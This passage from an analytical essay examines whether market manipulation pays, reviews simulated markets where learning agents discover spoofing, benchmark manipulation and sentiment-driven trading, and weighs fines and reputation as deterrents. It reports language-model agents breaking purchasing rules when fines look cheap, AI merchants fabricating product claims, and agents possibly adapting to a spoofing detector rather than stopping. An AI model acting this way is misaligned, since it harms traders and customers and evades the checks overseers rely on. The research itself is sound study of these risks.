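The profits in known cases also do not show whether manipulation is profitable on average, because failed schemes attract less attention. If nine schemes in ten lost $1.2 million each and the tenth made $10 million, manipulation would lose money on average, but a regulator who noticed only large price rises would see only the profitable scheme.

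Tests for manipulation can also flag honest trades that look like it. Suppose that manipulators distort 1 percent of closing prices, and that a test flags 90 percent of those but also 10 percent of honest ones. Out of 10,000 closing prices, the test flags 90 manipulated ones and 990 honest ones, so more than nine in ten of the prices it flags are honest. A Senate committee mistook the stock pools' honest trades for manipulation, even though it had far more than price data to go on.

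Manipulation could still be common and profitable because of outside positions, even if Fischel and Ross were right about buying and reselling. Testing their claim would require knowing everything a manipulator held.

The Karachi records come closest to meeting these objections. The arrival of new brokers cannot explain the brokers' profits, because anyone who wanted to become a broker had to buy an existing licence, and few were for sale. The same brokers tended to keep trading for themselves in the same stocks, and the gap in returns appeared in each third of the 32 months. Outside positions probably don't explain the profits either, because Karachi had no formal derivatives market at the time and the profits came from the share trades themselves.

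The possibility that the brokers were trading on inside information or ahead of their customers' orders is harder to rule out. Khwaja and Mian reply that a broker with good news would buy, and would have no reason to keep buying and selling the same shares. That explains the back-and-forth trading well, but some of the 48 points could still come from information. The brokers also had unusual advantages. They paid little to trade, they held most of the seats on the exchange's board, and the authorities had hardly ever prosecuted a broker.

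Changes in enforcement provide another test of whether manipulation deters itself. If manipulators lost money anyway, stricter enforcement would have little left to deter. Comerton-Forde and Putniņš estimated that a 1 percent increase in a regulator's budget per stock reduces closing price manipulation by 2 percent and raises the prosecution rate by 1.5 percent. The estimate relies mainly on changes over time, and budgets rose steadily in both countries, so anything else that made manipulation less attractive during those years could explain part of the effect.

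## What trading algorithms learn in simulated markets

A profitable manipulation can exist in a market without anyone finding it. In the earlier example of a round trip with square-root impact, the trader pays 408 for four shares and later sells them for 412. An algorithm learning by trial and error would make four large payments and then receive one large sum, while prices also moved for reasons other than its own trades. It would have to try this combination of trades by chance and then attribute the gain partly to the way it bought.

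Researchers have used simulated markets to test whether algorithms can learn to manipulate. A success shows less if the designer rewards manipulation directly or includes spoofing in the list of available actions, because the agent then has little left to discover. The harder test is whether an agent rewarded only for profit learns to manipulate on its own.

### Manipulation supplied in advance

Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, left their agent the least to discover for itself. They trained what they call a manipulator by rewarding it with a bonus whenever it changed its position, as a rough stand-in for wash trading and similar practices. The agent traded at recorded cryptocurrency prices, which its own orders could not move, so it could not profit from manipulation and had a reason to trade often only because of the bonus.

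*Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) modelled spoofing and pinging (sending orders to detect what other traders want to do). According to Tsaknaki and colleagues, the designers defined the honest and manipulative actions beforehand, and the agent learned when to use each as trading costs, penalties and liquidity varied. Such an experiment can show when spoofing is worthwhile, but the agent did not have to invent it.

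Mizuta (2020), in *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?*, used a genetic algorithm to search for a trading strategy in an artificial market instead of specifying one. A genetic algorithm tests many candidate strategies, keeps those that perform best, and combines and alters them to make new candidates. The algorithm found a manipulative strategy, although Mizuta had not meant it to. Tsaknaki and colleagues describe the result as a pump and dump that worked through agents who follow trends. The market therefore contained traders whom a manipulator could exploit, but the algorithm found the method of exploiting them through its search.

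### Trading at a loss to move a benchmark

In *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark*, Shearer and Rauterberg (2022) gave the manipulator an outside position. The agent traded in a simulated market and also held a contract whose value depended on a benchmark calculated from that market's trades. Its reward covered both the trading and the contract.

The benchmark was a volume-weighted average price, in which each trade counts in proportion to its size. If 900 shares trade at $10 and the agent buys another 100 at $10.50, the average rises to $10.05. The agent overpays by $50, but if its contract covers 5,000 shares, it gains $250 from the five-cent rise. If the other trades stay at $10, overpaying is profitable whenever the contract covers more shares than are traded during the benchmark period (1,000 in this example). Many real contracts are large enough, including those in the natural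 gas market that Zhang described.

*How Artificial Intelligence Will Shape Securities Regulation* (Rauterberg, 2025) describes the two learning methods the researchers used. A deep Q-network estimates the value of each action on a fixed list. Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) uses one neural network to choose an action from a continuous range and another to estimate how good the choice is. The researchers trained the two kinds of agent separately. Although nobody had told them to move the benchmark, both learned to trade heavily at a loss because the contract gained more than the trades lost.

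The designers supplied the motive, since an agent rewarded only for its trades would have had no reason to accept those losses. But the motive is realistic, because a firm that holds such contracts and trains an algorithm to maximise the firm's total profit would give it the same motive without thinking about manipulation.

The designers also had good reason to expect manipulation to be profitable. *An Agent-Based Model of Financial Benchmark Manipulation* (Rauterberg, Shearer and Wellman, 2019) had already simulated a manipulator whose simple preset strategy lost money in the market but gained more on the benchmark. The later experiments added evidence that an algorithm could find such a strategy itself.

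The people on the other side of the contract bear most of the cost. Other traders in the market can gain, because the manipulator buys from them at high prices or sells to them at low ones. Rauterberg points out that these traders therefore have no incentive to report the manipulator unless they also hold a contract. Shearer and Rauterberg found that total gains from trading, excluding the contract, fell, but the other traders could still have gained. If the manipulator loses $100 on its trades and the others gain $60, the total falls by $40.

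### Learning a round trip in 500 attempts

Tsaknaki and colleagues gave their agent no outside position, so any profit had to come from buying and selling the shares, as in Fischel and Ross's argument. The agent had to start and finish each 21-step episode with no shares. It could see only its current holding, the time and the price.

A trade moved the price permanently by an amount proportional to its size raised to the power 0.1. A purchase ten times as large therefore moved the price only 26 percent further, compared with more than three times as far under square-root impact. Because size mattered so little, the kind of round trip in the earlier example, with small purchases and one large sale, was unusually profitable. Each trade also had a temporary cost that grew with the square of its size, which limited how large a profitable trade could be.

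The agent used DDPG and trained for 500 episodes. Tsaknaki and colleagues compared it with a trader who knows the form of the impact formula but has to estimate its three numbers. This trader estimates them from 500 ordinary large orders, each split evenly over 21 steps, and then calculates the best round trip. A second version of the trader uses 5,000 orders. The comparison also included two strategies that use the true numbers. One comes from a general optimisation program, and the other is the best strategy with a single buying speed and a single selling speed.

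The table shows the average gain over 1,000 new round trips, in ten-thousandths of the model's unit of money. For the traders who estimate, this figure is averaged over 100 repetitions of the whole procedure. In the first three rows, an asterisk marks gains that differ significantly from zero at the 5 percent level.

| Strategy | High volatility | Intermediate volatility | Low volatility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
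| True numbers, any speeds | 48 | 25 | 23* |
| True numbers, two speeds | 32 | 14 | 13* |
| Learning agent, 500 episodes | 11 | 5* | 5* |
| Estimated from 5,000 orders | −4,082 | 1 | 13 |
| Estimated from 500 orders | −5,942 | −2,562 | −1,071 |

Given equal data, the learning agent did far better than the trader who estimated. At intermediate volatility, it did better even when that trader had ten times as much data, though not at low volatility.

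The trader with 500 orders probably lost so much because it treated poor estimates as exact. Even at low volatility, the standard error of the estimated temporary cost was about two-thirds of the true cost. A trader who underestimates this cost will trade too much, and the loss grows with the square of the trade's size. A more careful trader would have allowed for the uncertainty by trading less, or not at all, so the comparison makes the learning agent look better than it might against one.

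Manipulation could deter itself through these losses. At high volatility, 46 percent of the traders who estimated from 500 orders had statistically clear losses within 1,000 round trips, so they could have learned to stop manipulating.

### Profitable but hard to find

At high volatility, none of the strategies made a statistically clear profit, including those that used the true numbers. Manipulation was still profitable on average. In this model, volatility makes the gain from a fixed series of trades harder to detect but does not change its expected value, because the random price movements average zero.

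The strategy from the optimisation program gains about 0.0024 per round trip, judging by the results at the two lower volatility levels. A trader would need roughly 800 round trips at low volatility, and about 55,000 at high volatility, for the average gain to be two standard errors above zero. The high level is the most realistic of the three because Tsaknaki and colleagues based it on Microsoft's share price in April 2018.

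Manipulation can be hard for an algorithm to find even without noise. When Tsaknaki and colleagues gave an optimisation program the exact formulas and started it from 500 random points, it ended at many strategies with different profits. Some strategies that looked similar had quite different expected gains. A learner that improves its strategy in small steps can likewise get stuck on a less profitable one.

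An agent that has not found a profitable manipulation is harmless for now, but it has not learned from losses to avoid manipulation. More data, a calmer market or a better search method could change its behaviour. If Fischel and Ross were right that manipulation loses money, protection against it would last longer, because better learners would only discover the losses sooner.

### What the reward favoured

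It is less clear that the agent of Tsaknaki and colleagues discovered manipulation by learning from its profits. If the agent trades v shares at price S, with sales counted as negative, and κ (kappa) sets the temporary cost, its reward for that step is

S × v − κ × v²

This formula gives the agent a positive reward for buying shares, which costs money, and a negative one for selling them. If we ignore the temporary cost, an agent that buys a share at 100 and sells it at 104 earns 4 in cash, but its reward is 100 for the purchase and −104 for the sale, or −4 in total.

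Tsaknaki and colleagues acknowledge that the formula favours buying at every step and that this explains why the agent learned to buy. When they reversed the sign of the first term to match the cash flow, the agent learned to sell first. Selling first is also profitable in their market, where price rises and falls are symmetrical. But a sale brings in cash immediately, so an agent that optimised only the current step's reward would learn to sell without learning anything about price impact.

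The agent did not have to discover the second half of the manipulation either. It bought for 20 steps and then had to sell everything in the last step, because the rules required it to finish with no shares. In this market, a series of small purchases followed by one large sale is what makes money.

The agent still needed to choose the right size. For 20 equal purchases of v shares followed by one sale, the model implies an expected gain of

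0.021 × v^1.1 − 0.126 × v²

This is positive only if each purchase is smaller than about 0.14 shares, but the agent could trade up to 15 shares per step. The largest possible gain is about 0.0005, at 0.07 shares per step. The agent's average gain was also about 0.0005 at the two lower levels of volatility, so it must have learned to trade in small amounts. The reward for a single step cannot explain this, because at any price above one cent that reward is highest when the agent buys the full 15 shares. Perhaps the agent learned to keep its trades small from the cost of the forced sale.

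The variation in the agent's gains is another reason for doubt. Their standard deviation was about 2.6 times the volatility at all three volatility levels, as expected if the agent traded in nearly the same way each time. If it had learned from noisy profits, more noise would probably have changed what it learned. High volatility therefore seems to have obscured the agent's profit in the test rather than prevented the agent from learning the strategy.

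The agent's small trades also help explain why its profit at intermediate volatility was statistically clearer than that of the strategies with the true numbers. Those strategies gained three to five times as much, but their results varied much more.

The experiment shows that a standard learning method can end up with a profitable manipulation after only 500 attempts. A better test of discovery would use the agent's final cash as its reward and let it decide when to sell.

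### Cycles of buying and selling

In *Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets*, Zhou, Chen and Wei (2026) did let their agent choose when to sell. The agent played a large investor in a market with 20,000 small investors, most of whom tended to buy after the price rose and sell after it fell. It started with enough money to buy a quarter of the tradable shares at the initial price, and could trade for 2,000 days, or about eight years.

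Zhou and colleagues trained a small neural network to decide each day how much to buy and sell. They used an evolutionary algorithm, which tried 40 versions of the network in each of 800 generations and favoured those with the highest return. The algorithm scored each version only on its results over the whole period, which avoided the difficulty of judging each purchase separately.

They then tested the trained network in 20 runs with different random orders from the small investors. It made money in every run, with a mean return of 37.7 percent. On average it went through nine cycles. In a typical cycle it bought shares for 26 days, bought and sold at the same time for 38 days to push up the price, sold over the next 130 days and then waited for about a month.

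A return of 37.7 percent over eight years is only about 4 percent a year, but simpler strategies lost money. Buying and holding lost 33 percent, because the price tended to return to its initial level. Three rules based on the previous five days' price change lost between 0.6 and 3.9 percent. Profitable manipulation was possible in this market, but a trader using those rules would not have found it.

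Some of the manipulation was built into the simulation. The large investor could make wash trades, which were assumed to raise the price, and small investors reacted less to price movements while the large investor was selling. Neither feature was essential. When Zhou and colleagues removed the effect of wash trades, the trained agent's mean return rose slightly, from 36.7 to 39.7 percent. Removing the weaker reaction hardly changed the return.

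The original agent also received a bonus for completing cycles, so Zhou and colleagues trained another without it. The second agent still produced 6 to 11 cycles and made a trading profit of 51 percent, compared with 43 percent for the first. This is better evidence than the original result that an agent can discover the cycles unaided. A simpler network with no memory of earlier days also learned the cycles.

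The small investors' tendency to follow each other mattered little. At the setting Zhou and colleagues used, the large investor's orders were about 140 times as large as the demand from this herding. In a simplified set of equations for the market, the cycles were nearly as strong without the herding. The agent was mainly exploiting the assumed formula for price impact, in which the price moves with the square root of net demand, rather than the small investors' mistakes.

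Zhou and colleagues conclude that square-root impact is necessary for the cycles, because they found no sustained cycles in their equations when impact was linear. This fits Huberman and Stanzl's proof that permanent and constant impact must be linear to rule out profitable round trips. But Zhou and colleagues' evidence is indirect, since it comes from the simplified equations and not from an agent trained in a market with linear impact.

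The linear rule also made the impact of small orders much weaker, which may be why the cycles disappeared. An order for 1 percent of normal daily volume would move the price by 0.08 percent under the square-root rule but by only 0.008 percent under the linear one. In the abstract, Zhou and colleagues write that linear impact makes the market stable when only small investors trade, but in their analysis they write that it makes the same market unstable if herding is moderately strong. The absence of sustained cycles would not rule out profit, because agents with too little money to sustain cycles in the equations still learned profitable strategies in the simulation.

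The training would be hard to copy in a real market. The evolutionary algorithm tested 32,000 versions of the network, each for at least eight simulated years, or more than 250,000 years of trading in total. This took four and a half hours on a computer.

### An agent that chooses the tone of its posts

The agents described so far could influence others only by trading. The agent in *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (Byrd, 2025) could also do so through social media posts. About every 30 seconds, it chose two numbers. One set how many shares to buy or sell. The other, between −1 and 1, set how negative or positive a post about the stock should be, and a language model wrote the post. The agent's reward was the percentage change in the value of its portfolio, and it had no information about what either number meant.

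Another trader in the simulation read a sample of recent posts about once a minute, used a separate language model to classify their tone, and bought or sold accordingly. Byrd ran both traders in a simulated exchange that replayed real orders from five days of trading in nine securities, including Apple, Nvidia and a fund that tracks the S&P 500.

When the agent could post, its average daily profit rose by 50 percent, from about $533 to $803. Profits rose for seven of the nine securities. Byrd concludes that the agent learned to use its posts to make the other trader buy or sell in ways that benefited the agent.

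The other trader's losses grew by 14 percent, from about $17.30 to $19.75 a day, which is far too little to account for the agent's extra $270. The rest must have come from the replayed orders. Byrd's explanation could still be right if the other trader's orders moved the price and the agent profited by trading against the replayed orders. But the agent could also have found a better trading strategy by chance.

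The standard deviation of its profits was above $1,000 for all but one security, with only 20 runs for each. If the runs are independent, the $270 increase is about 1.4 standard errors, too small to rule out chance. Both experiments used the same five days, so comparing results within each day might give a clearer answer.

Byrd also measured these profits on the same hour of trading the agent had trained on. In an earlier test without the other trader, the agent made more than $500 on average in the training hour but only about $20 in a half-hour later the same day. Most of its profit apparently came from learning the details of one hour. It is unknown whether its way of choosing posts would work on another day.

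Byrd reports that an agent in a 2022 study found spoofing to be the most profitable strategy when other traders watched the order book, even though nobody had intended it to. The study also looked at how to train an agent not to spoof.

### Targets that cannot learn

In most of these experiments, the manipulator learns but its targets do not. Byrd's sentiment trader keeps trading on the posts however much it loses, and the replayed orders stay the same whatever the agent does. The small investors in Zhou and colleagues' market follow the same rule for eight years. Tsaknaki and colleagues use a formula for how the price responds instead of simulating other traders.

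These experiments therefore cannot test whether manipulation stops being profitable once other traders adapt. Byrd suggests replacing the sentiment trader with one that also learns, and looking for the level of manipulation at which it starts ignoring the posts.

Wang and colleagues let the spoofer's targets adapt in their simulations, and spoofing still worked. But the spoofer itself followed a fixed strategy. If it had also been able to learn, it might have found new ways to mislead the targets, or it might have stopped spoofing.

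Adaptation by other traders might not help much against benchmark manipulation. In the 2019 version of the benchmark model, the traders used equilibrium settings both with and without the manipulator, and the manipulator still profited. The traders all followed zero-intelligence strategies, which ignore the order book, so they could respond only in limited ways. But even a clever trader has no reason to stop selling to someone who overpays. Those on the other side of the manipulator's contract are the ones who need to adapt, and the simulation gave them no decisions to make.

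The source of the price impact matters as much as the targets. In the benchmark experiments, the price moved because the agent's orders met other traders' orders in a simulated order book. In the experiments by Tsaknaki and colleagues and by Zhou and colleagues, it moved according to a formula the researchers chose. Before training any agent, Tsaknaki and colleagues proved that their formula allows profitable round trips. They say their experiment concerns whether an algorithm can find such opportunities where they exist, so it is not evidence that real markets contain them.

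As Lee showed, two models can agree about the impact of a single large order while only one of them allows profitable manipulation. An algorithm trained in the wrong model could learn a strategy that loses money in the real market. If prices were volatile, the algorithm's owner might not notice the losses for a long time.

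## Punishment and reputation as deterrents for learning agents

The trading agents that learned to manipulate simulated markets faced no regulator, and most of the traders they misled kept dealing with them regardless of the outcome. A fine or a loss of business could make a profitable manipulation unprofitable. Only the loss of business would come close to self-deterrence, because customers who leave a manipulator are just protecting their own interests.

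### How large a fine has to be

In the standard economic account, a penalty deters a one-off offence if its size times the chance of incurring it exceeds the gain. The penalty includes any profit the offender has to give back. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) traces this account to Gary Becker's work in 1968.

If regulators prosecute about one in 300 manipulations of closing prices, as Comerton-Forde and Putniņš estimated, the penalty must be about 300 times the gain to deter manipulation. A trader who makes $10,000 by distorting a closing price would have to expect to pay about $3 million if prosecuted.

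Few offenders can pay 300 times what they gained. A firm with $50 million can lose at most $50 million, so at this rate no fine would deter it from a manipulation worth more than about $167,000. *Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) mentions a record $920 million settlement that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator, reached in a 2020 spoofing case. If the chance of prosecution for spoofing were also one in 300, even that sum would offset a gain of only about $3 million.

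Human traders can face prison on top of other penalties. For AI systems, *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) suggests reducing a learning agent's reward, limiting what an agent may do, and excluding it from the network in which it trades.

### When lost business is enough

Let g be the gain from a lie and p the chance that others find out. Let l be the amount the liar then loses in each later round of dealing, and d the weight the liar puts on the next round compared with the present one. A loss in the next round counts as dl today, a loss in the round after that as d²l, and so on. These add up to l × d/(1 − d), so the lie does not pay if

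g ≤ p × l × d/(1 − d)

Suppose an AI sales agent can make an extra $200 by lying about a product. The chance of exposure is 50 percent, exposure costs the agent $50 in every later round, and d is 0.9. The expected loss is 0.5 × 50 × 9 = $225, which is more than the $200 gain, so the agent does better by being honest. The same comparison applies to an agent that plans to lie in every round until someone exposes it, because each lie adds the same gain and the same expected loss.

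The claim that honesty will be the best policy for AI systems therefore depends on four assumptions. Other parties must discover lies, they or people they talk to must deal with the system again, the system must be unable to escape its record, and it must care about later rounds. If any one of these fails, the $200 lie can be profitable.

| Change to the example | Largest gain that lost business deters |
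| --- | --- |
| None | $225 |
| The chance of exposure is 10% | $45 |
| Each round has only an even chance of leading to another (d = 0.45) | $20 |
| The liar takes a new name and recovers after five bad rounds | $92 |
| The agent cares less about the future (d = 0.5) | $25 |

A good reputation must also be worth something. If competition leaves an established honest seller with no more profit than a newcomer, exposure costs the seller nothing, so l is zero.

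### Finding out about lies

Listeners often have other sources of information, which is one reason to expect lies to fail. *Manipulation and Information Acquisition* (Barbosa, 2011) models a trader who buys or sells a share, makes a public announcement about it and then closes the position. The trader announces truthfully only if investors have another source of information or if somebody occasionally punishes manipulation.

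In a simplified version, a share is equally likely to be worth $0 or $100, so its price is $50. The trader has a tip that is right 80 percent of the time, and investors believe whatever the trader announces. If the tip is favorable, the trader can buy, announce the good news and sell at $80. The trader could instead bet on a fall and announce bad news, which would lower the price to $20. The gain is $30 either way, so the trader has no reason to tell the truth and investors have no reason to keep believing the trader.

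Now suppose that investors also get their own tip, which is right 80 percent of the time. If the trader's tip is good, theirs will be good 68 percent of the time. An honest announcement still raises the average price to $80, for a gain of $30. A false one lowers it only to about $36, for a gain of $14. The trader now earns more by being honest, even if they never deal with these investors again.

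Unlike the information seekers in Aggarwal and Wu's model, who made manipulation more profitable, Barbosa's investors learn something about the share itself.

Often only the speaker knows the truth. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies online shops where AI merchants might falsely call a product organic or clinically tested. The platform cannot check these claims and sees only complaints, some of which satisfied customers make by mistake.

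Yang and colleagues also assume that customers scrutinise trusted sellers less. With their parameter settings, a customer misled by the most trusted seller is about a fifth as likely to complain as one misled by the least trusted. A good reputation therefore gives the seller more to lose but also makes exposure less likely.

### Dealing with strangers

A seller who lies to a one-time customer can still lose business if later customers hear about the lie. Online ratings spread this information about human sellers. For AI agents, *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) cites research in which gossip about past behaviour stabilised cooperation even when the feedback was noisy.

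Reputation may only make lies rarer, though. Barbosa describes a model by Benabou and Laroque in which an opportunistic insider repeatedly makes announcements to investors. To keep their trust, the insider limits how often he lies, but he still lies occasionally because that trust makes lying profitable.

*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) describes a game in which language-model agents shared a biosphere and could attack one another after announcing their intentions. Giving the agents a memory of one another's reputations raised the survival rate from 26 to 32 percent when the rules did not allow lying, and from 40 to 47 percent when they did, but it barely changed the number of attacks.

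### Starting again under a new name

Anyone who wants an AI agent to win business has a reason to give it a lasting identity. *Synergy* (2026), which presents a general-purpose agent, points out that without one, every counterpart is a stranger and nobody can delegate work based on a track record. A company that has spent years building a brand would also lose something valuable by dropping its name, even if its software could switch identities.

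*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes tying each agent to a verified human principal, the person answerable for it. Others could then see when several agents belong to the same person. If an agent registered dozens of identities to praise its own work, the reputation system could trace the praise to one principal and ignore it.

Such a system would have to work without reliable identities. AI agents cost almost nothing to copy, and according to *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), no current standard guarantees that agents that appear separate are in fact separate. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) summarises older results on fake identities. Douceur showed that without a central authority to vouch for identities, nobody can prevent fake ones under realistic assumptions. Cheng and Friedman proved that someone with fake accounts can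 exploit any reputation rule that treats all accounts alike. Some rules that treat accounts differently can resist this, for example by starting from accounts the user already trusts.

Another defence is to distrust all newcomers. Friedman and Resnick found that this distrust results from letting people replace their pseudonyms easily, and it hurts honest newcomers too. In the sales example, an exposed liar who takes a new name earns $50 less in each of five rounds, which deters lies that gain up to $92. To deter the $200 lie, newcomers would have to earn about $109 less in each of those rounds, whether or not they had ever lied. Friedman and Resnick propose instead giving each person one free pseudonym that they cannot replace, which standard cryptography makes possible.

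*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) treats reputation as capital that an agent can preserve or cash in. A better reputation brings more business, which gives the agent more to lose but also more of other people's money to take.

Suppose an agent handles $1,000 of customers' money in each round and keeps 5 percent, or $50. It could steal half of the money once, but it would then certainly lose all later business. With d at 0.9, the theft gains $500 and costs the agent future income worth $450. If a better reputation brought ten times as much business, both sums would grow tenfold and theft would still pay. If the agent could take only 40 percent of the money, theft would not pay at any scale.

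Gatta and colleagues also consider stakes, which are deposits that an agent forfeits if it misbehaves. In the sales example with new names, a deposit of $216 would be enough. The agent has a 50 percent chance of losing it, which raises the expected loss by $108 to $200. But a stake also makes honest work more expensive, and Gatta and colleagues note that it can change how much effort an honest agent puts in.

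### How much the future counts

The company behind an AI system usually wants customers next year as well as today. It may also be able to make the system equally patient, since in many reinforcement learning methods the designer chooses d.

Choosing d is hard because it applies to each step, and a fast agent takes many steps. An agent that acts once a second with d at 0.99 gives a loss ten minutes away a weight of 0.99⁶⁰⁰, or about 0.0024, so a $1 million fine would count as about $2,400. As Byrd points out, penalties for breaking financial regulations can arrive years later, and by then the agent's training may be over. An owner's concern about later penalties therefore deters an agent only if it shapes what the agent learns or the instructions it follows.

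### Putting the penalty into the reward

A learning agent can receive a penalty as a lower reward and learn from it, or it can foresee the penalty and avoid the offence. Byrd tested the first possibility with spoofing.

The simulated stock market contained 1,010 other traders, ten of whom predicted short-term price movements from the order book. Byrd first wrote a spoofing program and used its orders to train a neural network to recognise spoofing. The network gave each sequence of 20 actions, such as placing or cancelling an order, a score between 0 and 1. It misclassified 37 of about 520,000 test sequences.

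Byrd then put a profit-seeking agent into the market. It used Q-learning, the method that deep Q-networks build on. The agent could buy, sell, place buy orders slightly below the current price, and cancel those orders. It learned to spoof without being told to.

To discourage this, Byrd multiplied the agent's reward for closing a profitable position by one minus the detector's score. A $1,000 profit with a score of 0.9 counted as $100. In another version, the detector left the reward unchanged and made the agent less likely to choose suspicious actions.

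| Agent | Average daily profit | Average detector score | Average loss of the order-book readers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed honest strategy | $517 | 0.000 | $1,654 |
| Learner without waiting orders | $405 | 0.000 | $1,776 |
| Unrestricted learner | $61,764 | 0.755 | $756,587 |
| Learner with penalised reward | $19,987 | 0.072 | $86,130 |
| Learner with adjusted choices | $21,871 | 0.043 | $83,964 |

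The penalty worked even though it never exceeded the profit. It was immediate and followed nearly every sequence that the detector recognised, so it did not have to be hundreds of times the gain, and the agent could also make money honestly.

Byrd concludes that the penalised agents stayed profitable without learning to spoof. But the traders who read the order book still lost about 50 times as much to them as to the fixed honest strategy. Perhaps the agents had found better honest strategies, since they could use more kinds of orders than the restricted learner. They may also have misled those traders in ways the detector missed. Byrd measured spoofing by the detector's score, so the experiment can't show whether they did, and he accepts that the method inhibits only behaviour the detector recognises.

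Learning agents may adapt to a detector rather than stop manipulating. *The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) accounts for this risk in its proposals for supervising AI in finance.

### Agents that act on instructions

A language-model agent usually is not retrained after each penalty, so a penalty can change its behaviour only if the agent takes it into account when deciding what to do next.

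Punishment does not deter some agents. In the simulated society of *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), one agent, Anchor, received 54 of the 57 sanctions and went on committing crimes. Across all sanctioned agents, the median time from a sanction to the next crime was one hour of game time. Anchor's profile told it to create conflict, and in its reasoning it treated a report against it as more conflict rather than as something to avoid. More sanctions might even be an incentive for an agent with that goal.

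Punishment also failed to make language-model agents contribute more in a game described in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026). Four players received 20 tokens in each of ten rounds and decided how many to put into a shared pot. When players could pay to punish one another, human contributions in the final round rose by about 12 tokens, while those of language-model agents fell by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens. Some agents punished the most generous player from the start, which gives players no reason to contribute more.

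Okamoto and colleagues tested whether agents would foresee a fine and weigh it against the gain. Twelve language models acted as a company's purchasing assistant and had to choose a supplier of printer toner. The law required the supplier to have an environmental certificate. The cheapest supplier with one charged $5,200 and the cheapest without one charged $2,800, so breaking the law saved $2,400.

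When the instructions stated the rule as a requirement and mentioned no fine, ten of the twelve models obeyed every time. Okamoto and colleagues then added to the instructions that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400. Compliance fell from 100 to 34 percent for Gemini 3 Flash and from 100 to 48 percent for Gemma 4 31B, while five models still complied every time.

Becker's condition is consistent with the violations: if "unlikely" means a 10 percent chance, the expected fine is $240, far below the saving. But the condition does not explain why the same models obeyed when they knew of no fine. Okamoto and colleagues compare the result to a study of daycare centres in which parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they saw the fine as a price.

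A large fine also did not reliably restore compliance. In one version, the instructions said that the rule was not mandatory, but that an audit was likely and the fine was $7,200. Even with a 50 percent chance of an audit, the expected fine would be $3,600, more than the saving from using an uncertified supplier. Yet Gemini 3 Flash chose a certified supplier only 18 percent of the time. Being told that the rule was not mandatory seems to have affected its choices more than the expected fine did.

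In 96 percent of more than 6,000 violations, the model mentioned the rule in its stated reasoning, so an owner who read the reasoning would have had a good chance of noticing the violation.

### A reputation penalty for AI merchants

Yang and colleagues tested whether losing reputation could make language models more honest. Thirty AI merchants wrote product listings over six rounds, using catalogues from real brands. The researchers counted an added claim as fabricated if the product's full record did not support it. The platform could not see these records, so it had to rely on complaints.

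Satisfied customers complained by mistake about 5 percent of the time, so the platform ignored complaint rates up to about 7.5 percent. Complaints above that level lowered a merchant's rating, and with it the merchant's sales. The drop was steeper for highly rated merchants because customers scrutinized them less. In a related test, honest merchants kept all their sales under this rule, but only 89 percent without the allowance for mistaken complaints.

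The penalty alone hardly changed how much the merchants fabricated. They fabricated less only when a fall in their score also added a note to their instructions. The note told them to watch their reputation and sales and to reconsider whatever might have reduced them, but it did not mention honesty.

With the note and a memory that preserved the lesson, the share of added claims that were fabricated fell by 57 to 62 percentage points for Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B, the two models that fabricated most, and by 17 to 34 points for GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash. Without the memory, merchants started fabricating again once their ratings recovered.

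Yang and colleagues interpret this as self-interest, since the merchants lied when there was no penalty and held back when lying lost them sales. To check whether any extra text would have the same effect, they gave other merchants a neutral note at the same moments, and it changed almost nothing.

But they also report that when the original note appeared in every round, merchants became honest even if lying carried no penalty. The note's wording may therefore have caused most of the honesty, while the penalty may mainly have determined when the merchants saw the note. All four models are also much weaker than the best models of late 2026, which may be better at connecting lost sales with their own lies.

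### Laws built on intent

An owner can foresee a fine even if the algorithm cannot, and can change the algorithm's reward or instructions to avoid it. *Guardrails Between Agents* notes that courts, contracts and regulation still apply to the organisations that run AI agents. But the law on market manipulation is difficult to apply here because it often depends on what somebody intended.

Market manipulation has to be intentional to be illegal in the United States, but not in the United Kingdom, according to *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023). US law defines spoofing by the trader's intent, but an owner who trains an agent like Byrd's may intend only to make a profit. Byrd adds that the CFTC's guidance excludes reckless trading from the offence, so spoofing that an agent learned by accident might not be illegal.

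*Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) warns that crimes defined by intent would be hard to prosecute when the actor is an algorithm, and that this also shields the owner who benefits. The securities lawyer Joe Hall similarly wrote that AI agents threaten a doctrine that has always assumed an actor who means to mislead the market. His firm, Davis Polk, summarises his article in *Agentic AI and securities law* (2026).

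Manipulation cases are hard to win even against people. In *3 Rulings Show Hurdles To Proving Market Manipulation Fraud*, Beville and Rahill (2025) write that manipulation is extremely difficult to establish in criminal cases, often because prosecutors struggle to show that prices did not reflect legitimate supply and demand.

One response is to judge what the algorithm did and what its owner did to prevent it. Rauterberg describes the Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act, a bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced in December 2023. It would in effect replace intent with negligence by making people who deploy an AI system liable for its violations of securities law unless they had taken reasonable steps to prevent them.

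Reasonable steps might include testing an algorithm in a simulated market or training it with a detector like Byrd's. The owner would then have a reason to build the penalty into the reward, where it reaches the learner immediately. Making manipulation easier to prove would also reduce the penalty needed to deter it. If regulators could prosecute one instance in 30 instead of one in 300, a penalty of about 30 times the gain would be enough.

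Rules that ignore intent can also punish honest mistakes. In Barbosa's model, a regulator who treats a poor track record as evidence of manipulation may discourage honest forecasters from speaking. Barbosa cites studies of a 2003 settlement in which ten investment banks paid penalties over biased research. The settlement reduced conflicts of interest, but analysts' recommendations became less informative overall.

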